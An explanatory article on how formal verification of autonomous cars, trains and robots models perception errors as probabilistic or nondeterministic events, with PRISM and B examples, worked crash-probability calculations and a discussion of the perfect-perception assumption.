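# Detector errors as probabilistic events in the formal verification of autonomous systems

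## What does it mean to put a detector's mistakes into a formal model?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every possible behaviour. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon have used it on hardware or software, as Wing noted in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). Researchers now want the same kind of assurance for trains, cars and aircraft that sense their surroundings with neural networks. A car's detector, the learned component that uses sensor data to report whether objects are present and what they are, may overlook a pedestrian or report one where there is only a shadow. A proof about the car has to account for such mistakes, usually by modelling them as events, often with a probability attached. For example, a model may include a 0.1 probability that the detector misses an obstacle at a given moment.

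### The closed loop

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a self-driving vehicle as a repeating cycle with four components. A sensor, usually a camera, turns the current state of the world into an image. The detector estimates that state from the image. A controller turns the estimate into a command, such as a braking force or a steering angle. The physical system, meaning the vehicle with its speed and mass, responds to the command and ends up in a new state, which the camera captures in its next image. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control already work this way.

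A common example in this literature is TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and the angle between its heading and that line. TaxiNet estimates both from a colour photograph, and the controller steers by the estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses `s` for the true state and `s_est` for the estimate. The two sometimes differ because the network is trained on a finite set of images and encounters others in operation, in different light and weather.

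An object detector can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report something that is there. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, or of the wrong thing, such as a green signal when the real one is red.

Inside a loop, neither error is an accident in itself. A car whose detector misses a pedestrian at 150 metres keeps its speed, so it is closer when the next image arrives and the pedestrian fills more of the picture. The detector may well succeed then, while the car still has enough room to stop. The same miss at 15 metres may be fatal. A false positive makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is harmless on an empty road and dangerous with a lorry close behind. Deriving an accident rate from a detector's error rate on a set of photographs therefore requires working out how the loop responds to each error.

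### Checking every behaviour

Wing gives the general form of a verification problem as E, M ⊨ P, which means that in the environment E, the system M satisfies the property P. For a self-driving car, M is the car, E is the traffic, roads and pedestrians around it, and P might be that the car never hits anyone. A successful attempt produces either a proof that covers all behaviours or a counterexample, which is one behaviour that violates P. To write down E, the engineer has to state what the proof assumes about the world.

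Model checking is an automatic way of doing this. The engineer describes the system as a set of states, with rules for which state can follow which. A program then searches every state reachable from the starting state and checks whether any of them is bad. Ten thousand clean runs in a simulator don't rule out a failure in the next one, whereas an exhaustive search that finds no bad state proves that the model can't reach one. But the search covers only the model, so the model has to include everything that affects safety, in a form the program can handle.

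### Why the camera and the network stay out

There are too many possible camera images for any program to check one at a time. TaxiNet's input images are 360 by 200 pixels, small by current standards, with three colour values per pixel. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 500,000 digits. Specialised tools for neural networks avoid checking images individually by passing whole sets of them through the network at once and computing bounds on its possible outputs.

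These tools have improved a good deal, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. One object detector in the competition is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known detection network. Its proposers replaced the main body with a much smaller network to simplify verification, and its input is 52 by 52 pixels. The largest network with a stated size, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Networks can have billions, and Mitra and colleagues consider most realistic, state-of-the-art ones beyond what these tools can verify.

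The tools also prove only narrow properties of image networks. A typical task is to check whether the network's answer stays the same under every small change to the pixels of one photograph. For the YOLO network, a proof shows that at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence. A vehicle needs a guarantee more like "the detector reports every pedestrian", and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixels.

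*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal to bring simulators into the verification problem, starts from exactly this case: no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and certainly none that takes in weather, camera angle and light. One might try to define pedestrians by their parts. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, considers a condition built from legs, arms, a torso and a head. The trouble is that a leg is no easier to define in pixels than a pedestrian. (An engineer who had a working definition could program it directly and would hardly need to train a network.)

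Even if we fully understood the network, we would still have to model the camera and the scene. The same position on a taxiway can produce many different images, at noon, at dusk, in rain or through a dirty lens. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera as a map from each state to a probability distribution over images, but nobody has a formula for that distribution.

Some groups do try to model what the camera sees. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that computes geometrically which image a pinhole camera would capture in a synthetic road scene. Its largest scenes, with 800 triangle edges, took about an hour, though a later refinement scales much better. Other groups train a generative network to produce plausible images for each state, and their guarantees cover the images that this network can produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026)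 still relies on a "perception surrogate", a learned stand-in for the real source of observations. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies the verification of vision-based perception as an area of particular focus for the coming years.

A more drastic remedy is to remove the camera and the network from the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced them with a perception abstraction, a small map directly from the true state to a reported state. Its size depends on how many different reports the detector can give, not on the number of parameters or pixels. This made the TaxiNet loop small enough for PRISM, a widely used model checker, to answer a query over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

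The substitution also removes the need to define what a pedestrian looks like. Inside the model, "there is a pedestrian ahead" and "the detector has reported a pedestrian" are variables that are either true or false. A miss is a step at which the first is true and the second is false. But the model no longer contains any reason why the detector errs, so the modeller has to supply from outside when errors can happen and, if the model uses probabilities, how often.

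### Chances and open choices

A common form for such a model is a Markov chain, in which the next state is drawn with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is one. Where a piece goes next depends on its square and on the dice, and the route it took to get there makes no difference. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) casts the closed loop in this form: controller, vehicle dynamics and perception abstraction combine into a single Markov chain with one distinguished error state. The safety question becomes the probability that the chain ever enters that state. In PRISM's notation the query is

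`P=? [ F error ]`

where `F` means "eventually" and `P=?` requests a probability instead of a yes or no. For TaxiNet, an error is a position more than 8 metres from the centre line or a heading more than 35 degrees off it.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a Markov chain with choices added. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions and a function δ. For a state s and an action a available there, δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over the next state. Their example is a robot on a small grid. From one square it can head east or southeast, and if it heads east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The MDP assigns no probabilities to the choice between east and southeast. Computer scientists call this kind of open choice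 nondeterminism. It differs from a fair coin flip, which would mean that the robot chooses each direction half the time.

A strategy is a rule that settles every open choice. Once a strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and the error has a single probability. That probability depends on the strategy, so a model checker computes the highest and lowest values, `Pmax=? [ F error ]` and `Pmin=? [ F error ]`. If the robot makes the open choices, its designers look for the strategy with the best result. If the choices depend on the surroundings, safety analysts take the worst result, as though an opponent were choosing. Computer security involves actual opponents, and Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe MDPs in which the open choices are an attacker's possible moves.

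### Five looks at an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its detector gets five looks before it is too late to stop. If the detector reports the obstacle at any of the five, the vehicle brakes and stops in time. If it misses every time, the vehicle crashes. The probability of a miss is 0.1 at each look. In PRISM's language the whole model takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
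module approach
  misses  : [0..5] init 0;
  braking : bool init false;

  [] !braking & misses<5 -> 0.9: (braking'=true)
                          + 0.1: (misses'=misses+1);
  [] braking | misses=5  -> true;
endmodule
```

`dtmc` declares a discrete-time Markov chain. The first rule applies while the vehicle is not yet braking and has looks left. With probability 0.9 the detector reports the obstacle and braking begins, and with probability 0.1 the count of misses goes up by one. The second rule leaves the state unchanged once the vehicle is braking or has run out of looks. A crash is the state with five misses, so the query for its probability is `P=? [ F misses=5 ]`.

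To work out the answer by hand, let pₖ be the probability of an eventual crash when the detector has missed k times and the vehicle is not braking. After five misses the crash is certain, so p₅ = 1. Once the vehicle brakes, the probability is 0. For every k below five,

pₖ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × pₖ₊₁ = 0.1 × pₖ₊₁.

Working backwards gives p₄ = 0.1, p₃ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.001, p₁ = 0.0001 and p₀ = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so the vehicle crashes into 1 obstacle in 100,000. A model checker does essentially the same for larger models. It sets up one equation per state and very often solves the equations by repeated approximation. The crash figure assumes, among other things, that a miss at one look doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. Later sections examine these assumptions.

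To model a detector that is always right, the modeller changes 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0 in the same few lines. This is a small example of the perfect perception assumption. The count of misses then stays at zero, no path leads to the crash state, and the result is "safe". That result covers only the controller and the brakes, because the model no longer includes the detector's errors.

A modeller who does not trust any error rate can instead keep both outcomes and delete the numbers. The rule for a look splits in two, and either half may apply at any look:

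```
  [] !braking & misses<5 -> (braking'=true);
  [] !braking & misses<5 -> (misses'=misses+1);
```

Replacing `dtmc` with `mdp` at the top turns the model into a Markov decision process in which the detector can err at any time. The worst-case equation is pₖ = max(0, pₖ₊₁), which gives p₀ = 1, so the verdict is "unsafe" and the counterexample is five misses in a row. This outcome is hard to avoid when errors are unlimited, because the worst case can include a miss at every step. A "safe" verdict from a worst-case check is a strong result, because it means that no pattern of errors the model permits can lead to a crash, whatever the pattern's probability.

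An "unsafe" verdict can still be useful if one asks what would rule out the counterexample. Here, the vehicle is safe as long as the detector never misses all five looks. Mitra and colleagues describe a way to derive such conditions automatically, by finding the weakest assumption about the detector's sequence of reports that guarantees safety. This requires no error rate, but someone must then establish that the real detector meets the condition.

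The version with probabilities yields a number, which suits safety engineering, where standards often set an acceptable probability or rate of failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list assessing these "safety integrity levels" as one use of probabilistic model checking. The result is reliable only if the assumed miss probability of 0.1 is accurate. If the true miss probability is 0.2, the crash probability is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, which is 32 times as high. An error rate that is set too low can therefore lead a model checker to pass a system that should fail. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) raises this danger about earlier models fitted to data, and it is one reason some researchers use ranges of probabilities instead of single values.

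A model can also combine probability and nondeterminism. Suppose that on a wet road the vehicle needs longer to stop and gets only four looks, and that nobody knows how often the road will be wet. The modeller leaves the road surface as an open choice and keeps the 0.1 probability that the detector misses on each look. The smallest possible crash probability is then 1 in 100,000, on a dry road, and the largest is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, on a wet one, which is the figure a cautious engineer would quote.

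## What does a proof that assumes perfect perception establish?

The five-look model's "safe" result for a flawless detector means that the vehicle never enters a bad state if every report that reaches the controller is true. The result does not establish whether the vehicle could enter a bad state if even one report is false.

*An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*, by Mammar, Frappier and colleagues, uses m for the true value of something in the world and i for the value that a sensor passes to the controller, so perfect perception means m = i. The paper models a European standard for keeping trains apart, in which trackside sensors detect whether anything occupies a section of track. The model derives each section's reported state directly from the true positions of the trains, and the group proved that supervised trains do not collide in this model. The standard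 also has timers for "ghost trains", which include sensor failures that report an object where there is none. Ghosts of that kind never appear in the model because m = i for the track sensors.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe how such an assumption connects a proof to a real machine. In simplified form, with P for the property and A for the assumption:

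(model ⊨ P) and A ⇒ (real system ⊨ P)

A model checker can establish the first part, but someone has to establish A by other means, such as testing the detector. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems and sorted them by subject. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned concerned sensing or perception. They suggest that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it, so the assumption is probably much more common than this count indicates.

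### A locomotive in a shunting yard

A model from KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI in rail vehicles, does state the assumption. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues at the University of Düsseldorf built it and described it in a chapter of *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems* (2023). In the model, a locomotive moves around a shunting yard and uses a camera and a neural network to detect signals, wagons and people.

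The group wrote the model in B, a formal language built on logic and set theory that the rail industry has long used for safety-critical software. A B model has variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are statements that should hold in every reachable state. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen.

The part of the model called Environment represents the locomotive's surroundings. It contains the track layout, the train's true position, signals, points (movable rails that send a train onto one track or another), obstacles, and derailers (devices that force a vehicle off the rails before it can reach a protected track). Its events switch signals, move points, and turn derailers on or off.

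A second part, Vision, is the perception abstraction. One of its events records a correct reading of a signal. Others record a wrong reading, either of a real signal or at a place where there is none. In the version that *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) later connected to a real detector, a wrong reading is either a false stop signal or a false permission to proceed. A miss is a step at which a signal is visible but no detection event happens.

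The steering logic, Control, uses what Vision has recorded to compute how far the train may move. A separate part describes the train's movement, at first limited only by physics. The group then refined this part by adding a rule that the train may not go farther than Control permits.

Accidents are possible in this model because permission to move depends on Vision, while collisions depend on Environment. If Vision does not record a wagon on the track, Control may permit a movement that causes a collision. B modellers normally require that no reachable state violates an invariant, but here the group deliberately allowed violations to study the consequences of detector errors.

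### What the model checker proved

The safety requirement is that the train must not derail, enter a blocked section or hit anything, but it applies only when the detector correctly recognises point positions, stop signals, derailers and obstacles.

The complete model was too large to search. From any position the train could move any of up to 200 distances, and brake shoes (wedges placed on the rail) could lie anywhere. So the group made reduced models in which the train moves only forward and always by the same distance, on a track without brake shoes and with known positions for signals and points. They then added types of error one at a time.

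| Errors the reduced model allows | States | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 269,153 | 6.8 minutes |
| Also misread signals | 480,409 | 12.3 minutes |
| Also misread points | 807,001 | 23.4 minutes |
| Also a wrong idea of the current track after misreading points | over 16.7 million | abandoned after more than 530 minutes |

Even the smallest of these models lets the detector overlook a signal, so none of them has perfect perception built in. The assumption sits in the property that the group checked, which in shortened form is:

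```
G ( train moves forward ⇒ Y ( control has updated ∧ all detections are correct ) )
    ⇒ G ( no safety-critical situation )
```

`G` means "at every step" and `Y` means "at the step before". The model checker confirmed the formula for the first three models. But in any run where the train moves after a wrong or missing detection, the left-hand side is false, so the formula holds whatever happens to the train. Allowing misread signals therefore lengthens the search but strengthens the result only slightly, because the only new runs that could violate the formula are those in which the train stands still until the reading is right. Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues call the assumptions very strict and doubt that an AI system could meet them.

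To see what happens when detection fails, they stepped through 24 versions of the same journey, one without errors and 23 with various misses and misreadings. They also ran simulations with invented error rates. If the detector overlooks both a stop signal and a point that is still moving, the train derails. If it sees the point but overlooks the signal, the train enters a section where it may collide with something. If it sees the signal but overlooks the point, no harm results, because the signal always shows stop while the point is moving. The effect of a miss therefore depends on what else in the yard gives the same warning, which the conditional proof does not show.

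### Reasons to assume it anyway

The Düsseldorf group assumed perfect perception partly out of necessity. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the university's final report on KI-LOK, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) faced the same difficulty as those who tried to define a pedestrian, because correct obstacle detection has no mathematical description. They therefore restricted the formal model to the outer shell of the system, including the braking decision, and left the neural network to tests and robustness checks. They warn that the interaction between the two may be more complicated than it looks.

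The assumption also separates faults in the controller from faults in the detector. Suppose a controller calculates its stopping distance for dry rails, but the rails are wet, and the train hits a wagon that was detected from the start. If the model assumes perfect perception, this counterexample must result from a fault in the controller or the brakes, and further training of the neural network would not remove it.

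A result under perfect perception is useful as a baseline for the same reason. In the five-look model the baseline risk is zero, so misses account for the entire crash rate of 1 in 100,000. If the brakes also failed on 2 approaches in 100,000, a flawless detector would still leave two-thirds of the risk, and money would be better spent on improving the brakes than the detector.

A controller acts on reports and cannot detect when one is false, so it is fair to require only that it respond correctly to the reports it receives. Fisher, Dennis and Webster base a method on this in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013). They consider systems in which a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs and goals, makes the high-level decisions. They verify the choices the agent makes given its beliefs. A typical property would be "if the agent believes there is an obstacle ahead, it never chooses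 to accelerate".

The KI-LOK formula places no requirement on the controller once the train has moved on a wrong report. A property about beliefs still applies on such a run, so checking it can reveal a controller that reacts badly to a false alarm, for example by reversing into the wagon behind. But a car that overlooks a pedestrian and accelerates also satisfies the property. To conclude that right choices lead to safe outcomes, one must also assume that the beliefs are true, which is the perfect perception assumption again.

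Some proofs do not assume perfect perception. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal, Vogelbacher and Platzer, 2017) uses hybrid systems, which are models that combine continuous motion with the discrete decisions of a computer program. It proves that a robot avoids collisions even if its sensors are somewhat inaccurate. In effect, the proof replaces the assumption m = i with |m − i| ≤ Δ, where Δ is the largest possible error.

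A simplified version in one dimension shows how this works. A robot with speed v, braking deceleration b and reaction time τ needs a distance of v²/(2b) + vτ to stop. If its distance reading may be wrong by up to Δ, it has to start braking while the reading is still at least

v²/(2b) + vτ + Δ.

At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of half a second and an error of up to 2 metres, the required distance is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 metres. The proof then covers every pattern of errors within that bound, without using probabilities.

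A margin for errors of up to Δ suits a laser scanner that measures distances slightly wrong, but not a detector that misses objects. If a pedestrian stands 12 metres away and the detector reports an empty road, there is no distance reading to add a margin to, and no reasonable Δ covers the error.

### Two controllers with the same proof

The most serious objection to assuming perfect perception is that it can make a bad design look as good as a better one. Suppose the vehicle with five looks at a stationary obstacle could use either of two controllers. One brakes as soon as the detector reports the obstacle. The other waits for two reports in a row, a sensible precaution against stopping for a shadow. If the detector is always right, the first controller brakes at the first look and the second controller at the second. Both brake before the fifth look, so a model checker passes both.

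Now let the detector miss with probability 0.1 at each look, independently of the other looks. The one-report controller is the one from the earlier model, so its crash probability is still 0.00001. The two-report controller crashes whenever the five looks contain no two successive detections. Let cₙ be the probability of a crash when n looks remain and the controller has no report in hand from the look before. Either the next look is a miss, which leaves n − 1 looks, or it is a detection followed by a miss, which leaves n − 2. Hence

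cₙ = 0.1 × cₙ₋₁ + 0.9 × 0.1 × cₙ₋₂,

with c₀ = c₁ = 1, because a single look cannot supply two reports. This gives c₂ = 0.19, c₃ = 0.109, c₄ = 0.028 and c₅ = 0.01261. The two-report controller hits about 1 obstacle in 79, which makes it some 1,260 times as dangerous as the other.

More than half of that risk comes from the single sequence detection, miss, detection, miss, detection, which has probability 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729. In this sequence, the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the detector finds it three times out of five.

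A weaker assumption would have revealed the difference between the two controllers even without probabilities. Li and colleagues cite a safety guarantee by Yang that holds as long as no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. If the detector never misses more than two looks out of five, the one-report controller brakes by the third look, and a model checker can prove it safe. For the two-report controller, the model checker would return the alternating sequence above as a counterexample.

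So far the second controller seems to have nothing in its favour, but that is because the road has always had an obstacle on it. Suppose the detector also reports an obstacle on an empty road with probability 0.01 at each look, again independently. The figures for five looks are then:

| | Brake on one report | Brake on two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash, obstacle present | 0.00001 | 0.01261 |
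| Probability of needless braking, road empty | 0.049 | 0.0004 |

Which controller is better depends on how common obstacles are and how much harm a needless stop does. Suppose 1 stretch of road in 1,000 has an obstacle. Over a million stretches, the one-report controller hits 0.01 obstacles on average and brakes needlessly about 49,000 times, while the two-report controller hits 12.6 obstacles and brakes needlessly about 400 times. If all crashes are equally bad, the two-report controller is better only if more than about 1 needless stop in 3,900 causes a crash. That seems unlikely on an empty road at night but is less clear in dense motorway traffic. A model with perfect perception can't be used to make this comparison because it has no false alarms to suppress. In such a model, the only effect of waiting for a second report is a delay of one look.

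### Do fewer errors always mean more safety?

It is tempting to assume that, for a fixed controller, a better detector can only help. Whether that is true depends on the loop. Consider one state in which the detector may err with probability q. Let u be the probability of an eventual crash if it errs there, and w the probability if it does not. The overall probability of a crash from that state is

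q × u + (1 − q) × w = w + q × (u − w).

This rises with q only if u is greater than w, that is, if an error at that point makes a crash more likely. If no reachable state has u below w, a lower error rate never makes the system more dangerous. Both braking controllers meet this condition for misses, because another miss never improves their chances of stopping.

Fewer missed detections can make a system less safe. For example, a car is halfway over a railway crossing, and its controller brakes for anything ahead. The detector correctly reports a pedestrian some way beyond the crossing, and the car stops on the rails. If the detector had missed the pedestrian, the car would have cleared the track, and the next reading would still have come early enough for it to stop before reaching the pedestrian. The fault lies with the controller, but until someone corrects it, a detector with fewer misses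 will leave this car on the rails more often.

False alarms can reduce safety or increase it. A lorry close behind makes u greater than w, but if the detector has missed a pedestrian ahead, the same needless braking may save a life. When Gruteser and colleagues ran a real signal detector inside their train model, false stop signals halted the train before it reached any danger, so every run counted as safe. The share of safe runs fell to 63.2% after a filter removed the false detections along with some correct ones. A train that never departs is useless, so the KI-LOK requirements also cover the probability that the train completes its journey, and a false stop signal counts as a failure under that measure.

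Cleaveland, Ruchkin, Sokolsky and Lee explicitly assume this kind of ordering in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2022). Their immediate aim was to make model checking faster. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so modellers divide distances and speeds into intervals. A car between 20 and 21 metres from an obstacle could end up in any of several intervals at the next step. A conservative model includes all of these possibilities, which makes the search much larger.

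They solve this by ranking states by how likely they are to remain safe. For instance, one might assume that a car nearer the obstacle is never safer than one farther away at the same speed. They can then keep only the least safe of the possible next states in the model, which removes the open choice. In their experiments this made model checking about ten times as fast. If the ranking is correct, the computed probability of safety is never too high. In tests where the ranking held only approximately, the estimates stayed reasonably accurate but lost that guarantee.

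The same ranking supports the claim about misses if a miss never leaves the car in a higher-ranked state than a detection would have. This condition holds for a car approaching an obstacle on an open road, since a miss leaves it closer to the obstacle and moving faster. It fails for the car on the railway crossing, which would be safer a few metres farther on. An engineer can look for such exceptions by using a model checker to compute the crash probability from every state of a small model, then searching for pairs of states that contradict the ranking.

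## How are error rates written in by hand?

Early in a project there is often no detector to measure, so the modeller has to choose the error rates.

### An error as an event

Suppose a detector reads a stop signal as permission to proceed. The event for this error has a guard and an effect on what the controller believes. The pseudocode below uses rates from the KI-LOK shunting model for a signal at a distance of 21 to 30:

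```
event read_correctly(sig)
  when  sig is in view
  then  believed(sig) := shown(sig)

event detect_wrong_permission(sig)
  when  sig is in view and shown(sig) = stop
  then  believed(sig) := proceed

at each look at a stop signal, choose:
  read_correctly            0.649
  detect_wrong_permission   0.0351
  no event (a miss)         0.3159
```

The wrong reading changes `believed` but not `shown`, so the controller lets the train pass a stop signal. A miss leaves `believed` unchanged, so a wrong reading persists until the detector reads the signal correctly.

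The B language has no probabilities. The Düsseldorf group adds them with SimB, a simulator that runs on top of its model checker ProB. As *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) explains, the modeller writes a separate file of annotations. Some execute an event after a delay, and others choose between annotations with probabilities that must add up to 1. A probability can also be a formula that SimB evaluates in the current state, so an error rate can depend on distance. Because the delays and probabilities are outside the B model, the group can search the same model exhaustively without them or simulate it with different values.

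If an event's guard is false when the event is due to run, SimB drops the event and everything it would have triggered. An error annotated with a probability of 0.05 may therefore happen less often than that.

In PRISM, the guard, the probabilities and the effects all go into one rule:

```
const double p_wrong = 0.0351;
const double p_miss  = 0.3159;

module detector
  believed : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 nothing, 1 stop, 2 proceed

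  [look] in_view & shown=1 ->
      1-p_wrong-p_miss : (believed'=1)
    + p_wrong          : (believed'=2)
    + p_miss           : true;
endmodule
```

PRISM calculates the probability of an accident from all the paths through the model. SimB estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with random draws and counting the accidents. The estimate has some sampling error. In one of Vu's tests, a million simulated runs of a fair coin toss gave heads 49.93% of the time. But simulation still works when a model has too many states to search, as the full KI-LOK model does.

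### The KI-LOK simulations

Gruteser, Geleßus and colleagues made the error rates depend on the distance to the object, in eleven bands. They assumed that detection improves as the train approaches and that the detector is more likely to overlook something than to misread it. These are some of their rates:

| Distance | Signal read correctly | Signal misread | Signal missed | Wagon or person missed |
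|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 21–30 | 64.9% | 3.51% | 31.59% | 35.1% |
| 41–50 | 39.9% | 6.01% | 54.09% | 60.1% |
| 91–100 | 4.9% | 9.51% | 85.59% | 90.1% |
| 101–110 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.1% |

Derailers have the same rates as signals. Points are harder to recognise, and the simulated detector never reports them beyond a distance of 70. The group calls all these values "artificial" and hoped its industrial partners would provide precise ones.

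Each simulated drive ended when the train reached the end of a track or a safety-critical situation, such as a collision. The group tested and accepted two claims, that at least 99.9% of drives are safe and that at least 99.9% safely reach the intended destination. It published neither the number of runs nor an estimated accident probability, and it did not break the accidents down by type.

Acceptance is weaker evidence than it may seem. A test of this kind assumes the claim is true and rejects it only if such a bad result would then be very unlikely, which the group defined as a probability below 0.1%. With 1,000 runs, a standard test would accept the claim after five accidents and reject it after six, although the claim allows only one on average. A train with three times the permitted accident rate would pass about 92% of the time. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below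 1 in 1,000 would take about 6,900 runs without an accident.

The actual requirement is that accidents happen less often than with human drivers, and the group also chose its target of 1 accident in 1,000 drives only "for now". At that rate, a locomotive making ten such drives a day would have an accident every 100 days on average.

### Which numbers matter?

Even invented rates can show an engineer where to look. Suppose, as a simplification of the KI-LOK model, that the locomotive gets one look at a wagon in each of the eleven distance bands, and that a miss in one band doesn't affect the others. The two nearest bands each have a miss rate of 0.001, and the miss rates in the other nine multiply to 0.0325. The probability of missing the wagon every time is then

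0.001² × 0.0325 = 0.0000000325,

or about 3 in 100 million.

The nine distant rates hardly affect the result. If the detector detected nothing beyond a distance of 20, the result would still be only 1 in a million. But if both of the nearest rates were 20% instead of 0.1%, the result would be 1.3 in 1,000, which is above the group's limit. So an engineer with this model should test the detector at close range first.

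That advice depends on the brakes. If the locomotive needs a distance of more than 20 to stop, the two nearest looks come too late, and the probability of hitting the wagon is 3.25% on each approach. The error rates at longer distances then matter a great deal. Discovering this kind of dependence early in the design is useful because the speed limit, the brakes and the camera can still be changed.

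### An assumed failure that is not a detector error

A modeller can also assign a probability directly to a dangerous outcome. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) does this in a PRISM model of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility. The robot has four waypoints to visit and makes at most four moves. On each move it enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.01 (the parameter `p_err`), so its overall chance of entering one is at most 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If a move does not take it into a forbidden zone, the robot takes a radiation reading, which is critical with probability 0.02 and at warning level with probability 0.08.

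`p_err` is the probability that the robot ends up somewhere it should not be, whatever the cause. The robot might have overlooked a barrier, misjudged its position or skidded. Despite its name, `p_err` is not a detector error rate, because a detector error rate, such as a miss rate, describes the detector's reports, and the model has no variable for what the robot's cameras or laser scanner report.

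Converting between `p_err` and the detector's miss rate requires knowing how often the robot heads towards a forbidden zone. If it does so on 1 move in 10 and only the detector can stop it, a `p_err` of 0.01 corresponds to a miss rate of 10%. If it does so on 1 move in 50, the same `p_err` corresponds to a miss rate of 50%. Someone who tested the detector and entered its miss rate as `p_err` would therefore be entering the wrong quantity. The radiation sensor is perfect in this model, because the safety controller always receives the true level.

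PRISM also adds a probability to the model that nobody wrote in by hand. A critical reading is supposed to halt the robot immediately, but the rules for halting and for making the next move are in separate modules, and both apply after such a reading. In a Markov chain, PRISM chooses between competing rules with equal probability, so half the time the robot makes another move before it halts, and a new reading replaces the critical one.

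### Solving for the error rate

The modeller can leave the miss rate as an unknown, q, instead of inventing a value. Parametric model checking then produces a formula for the crash probability, and the engineer solves it for the largest q that meets the safety target. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) uses this technique to assess obstacle detection on driverless trains.

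The five-look vehicle is small enough to do by hand. If it brakes on a single report, its crash probability is q⁵. If it waits for two reports in a row, the earlier recurrence gives

q² + 3q³ − 4q⁴ + q⁵,

which is 0.01261 when q is 0.1, as before. Now suppose that at most 1 approach to an obstacle in 100,000 may end in a crash. The one-report controller can tolerate a miss rate of 10%, but the two-report controller needs one of about 0.3%.

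A requirement on misses alone would be easy to meet with a useless detector, since one that always reports an obstacle never misses. The false alarm rate therefore needs a limit as well. Suppose the vehicle may brake needlessly on at most 1 empty stretch in 1,000:

| Highest rate per look that meets the target | Brake on one report | Brake on two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | 0.02% | 1.6% |

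The engineer can now ask which of these two detectors is easier to build, before anyone has built either. The calculation uses no invented error rate, although the limits assume that errors at different looks are independent.

### What varying the numbers can and cannot repair

The main danger of hand-coded rates is that a precise result looks like a measurement. The figure of 0.0000000325 for the overlooked wagon has three significant digits, but it comes entirely from guesses. If the two nearest miss rates were 1% instead of 0.1%, the figure would be 100 times as high. Leuschel and colleagues say the difficulty is making sure that the probabilities capture what the AI does. The simulated train passed the test for reaching its destination with the hand-coded rates, but the real detector's false stop signals later brought it to a halt.

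In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies each uncertain error rate over a plausible range and checks whether the verdict changes. The exact rate doesn't matter if the system is safe at every value in the range, but if the verdict changes, the analyst knows which rate to measure.

The analyst should also vary the numbers together, not just one at a time. In the wagon example, raising either of the two nearest miss rates alone to 100% gives a probability of only about 3 in 100,000, well within the limit, but raising both to 20% pushes the probability over the limit. Fog or a dirty lens could easily raise both at once.

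Varying the error rates can't show the effect of an error that the model omits, because the omission fixes that error's probability at zero and leaves no parameter to change. The KI-LOK rates include no false detections of wagons or people, so the simulated train never stops for a pedestrian who isn't there. Such false alarms could keep a train from reaching its destination, but the simulated success rate doesn't account for them. The rates also depend only on distance. An analyst can raise them all to represent rain, but would have to add weather to the model to study a shower that begins halfway through the drive.

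HAZOP, a method long used in the process industries, can find some of the missing events by systematically examining each part of a system for possible deviations from what the designers intended. In the same volume as the KI-LOK chapter, Poorhadi and Troubitsyna use it to find how a cyberattack could alter messages between railway components, and then add the altered messages to a formal model. The same approach would work for a detector's reports. A report of a wagon might be absent, late, or wrong about which track the wagon is on. Each of these errors needs its own event, because a controller may handle one and fail on another, and each new event needs a rate.

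## How are measured error rates turned into transition probabilities?

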